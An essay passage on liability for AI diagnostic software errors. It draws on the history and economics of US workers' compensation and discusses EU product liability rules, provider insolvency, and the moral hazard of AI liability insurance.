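Workers' compensation is the best historical test of moving the cost of accidents to the owner of the machinery. Before it was introduced, an injured American worker generally had to prove that the employer was negligent. The employer could often avoid paying by showing that the worker or a colleague had been careless, or that the worker had accepted a known risk. An AI provider that blames the human reviewer makes a similar argument.

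Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with laws that made employers pay compensation regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that the family of a worker killed on the job could previously expect about half a year's earnings. Under the new laws, payments were worth roughly two to eight years' earnings in most states. Employers therefore had more reason to prevent accidents, while workers had somewhat less.

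The results differed by industry. Chelius (1976) studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states from 1900 to 1940, and found that they declined after states introduced workers' compensation. Buffum (1992) reanalysed the data with more control variables and still estimated a reduction, but in some versions of the analysis it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Fishback compared death rates in coal mining across the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for safety regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines and strikes. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate. Earlier laws that only weakened employers' legal defences were associated with a 20% increase, or about one extra death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum's separate estimates for coal were 19% and 25%.

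Moore and Viscusi (1989) used more recent data, combining a 1982 household survey with new federal figures on deaths by occupation. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference between coal and manufacturing to who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could watch the whole floor. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms, where a supervisor might need a full day to visit sixty men. They were paid by the ton, so some kept loading coal when they should have stopped to prop up the roof. Under the old law, a miner hurt by a roof fall could expect little or no money. Compensation meant miners stood to lose less money by taking that risk, and hiring enough supervisors to stop them would have cost mine owners more than paying the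 claims.

After the law took effect, the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia put more emphasis on first-aid teams and safety training, and such measures reduced insurance premiums. So liability seems to have led the owner to spend more on safety, even in an industry where deaths rose. The evidence comes from only one company's records, though, and Fishback and Kantor can't rule out that better reporting explains part of the rise in deaths.

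For AI, this suggests making the provider pay for errors that it can remove more cheaply than the hospital can catch them. For example, if software fails on scans from one brand of machine, the provider can fix the problem for every customer by retraining the software once. But the provider can do little from a distance about a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, and making the provider pay for that error could leave the hospital less careful.

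The comparison is inexact because miners risked their own lives, which limited how careless they were likely to become, whereas a radiologist's carelessness endangers patients. Fishback and Kantor argue that miners weren't worse off despite the extra deaths, because they had chosen to trade safety for higher earnings. Patients don't get to make that choice when their radiologist becomes less careful. On the other hand, a radiologist doesn't receive the compensation and may still face professional discipline.

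### Other objections to provider liability

Liability can discourage a company from learning about its product's risks, because investigating a danger and recording it may create evidence against the company. Ramakrishnan worries about this particularly for the most advanced AI models, because society relies heavily on their developers to discover what could go wrong.

The EU directive deals with part of this problem. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a company can't use its own failure to look for the defect as a defence. But the duty to disclose evidence could encourage companies to write less down. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that the government or independent experts should also check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

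Liability could also keep useful products off the market. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a scan reader prevents 100 deaths a year and causes five. If its provider must pay for the five deaths but cannot charge hospitals for most of the benefit, the provider may withdraw a product that saves a net 95 lives a year. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of such benefits. Galasso and Luo's study of polymer suppliers shows that withdrawal is a real danger, though in other work they found that liability can encourage invention.

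When a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, EU rules let the two agree that the manufacturer won't recover damages from the software company. Such an agreement makes it easier for the small company to sell its software but reduces its financial reason to test it, although victims can still sue the company directly.

Finally, liability has little effect on a provider that can't pay. A company with assets of €2 million loses the same amount whether the court awards €2 million or €50 million. The EU directive lets victims of a foreign manufacturer also claim from its importer or EU representative, and it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody can pay. Such schemes help victims but give providers no reason to invest in safety. The AI LEAD Act would let victims claim from the deployer instead, so a hospital, for example, would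 have reason to check a provider's finances before buying.

### Insurance and the incentive it can remove

Insurance makes it more likely that victims get paid. It can also encourage investment in safety by turning a possible judgment years from now into a premium that the provider pays today. If safer systems cost less to insure, a company that might otherwise rely on bankruptcy to escape a large claim has a reason to reduce its risk. The premiums on coal mines worked partly this way.

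In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) propose insurance for companies that make diagnostic software and argue that cover could also serve as a certificate of quality. They note that a software fault can affect many more patients than one doctor's mistakes. In one comparison they cite, AI took 0.74 minutes to read a CT scan and doctors took 3.62 minutes. A faulty system could therefore misread about five times as many scans as a doctor in the same period, and a provider may sell the same system to hundreds of hospitals.

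But insurance creates its own moral hazard. In Ge and Zhu's model, the insurer sees the losses but not the company's effort to prevent them. Suppose an insurer covers 90% of the damages in the tumour example and charges the same premium however accurate the software is. The provider's saving from removing an error then falls from €100,000 to €10,000. If the insurer could measure the improvement, it could reduce the premium by the other €90,000 and restore the full incentive.

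How well insurance works therefore depends on what the insurer can measure. Past claims are a poor guide to the software's safety because serious harm may be rare, the provider may have changed the software since, and a good radiologist catches the software's errors before they lead to claims. An insurer would learn more by testing the software without the radiologist. It could also make the provider pay part of each claim, much as American rules make some sellers of mortgages keep part of the risk.

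Insurers face another difficulty when every copy of a system shares a fault, because hundreds of hospitals could make claims at once. Accidents in different coal mines were mostly unrelated, so an insurer could spread the cost. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* accepts that insurers can limit moral hazard through pricing and oversight, but lists simultaneous losses among the problems that would remain.

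Some insurance may already be harder to get. Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, which leave affected providers to back their promises with their own capital. In Bauer's model, if cover were withdrawn for a long time, a provider could no longer credibly promise to pay more than a customer's actual loss if human oversight failed. Courts that no longer saw such promises working might then enforce them only up to the actual loss, even after insurance returned. The model uses assumed values, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted the legal argument behind it. The European Commission's report on the new directive and the availability of product liability insurance, due by December 2030, should provide better evidence on the insurance market.
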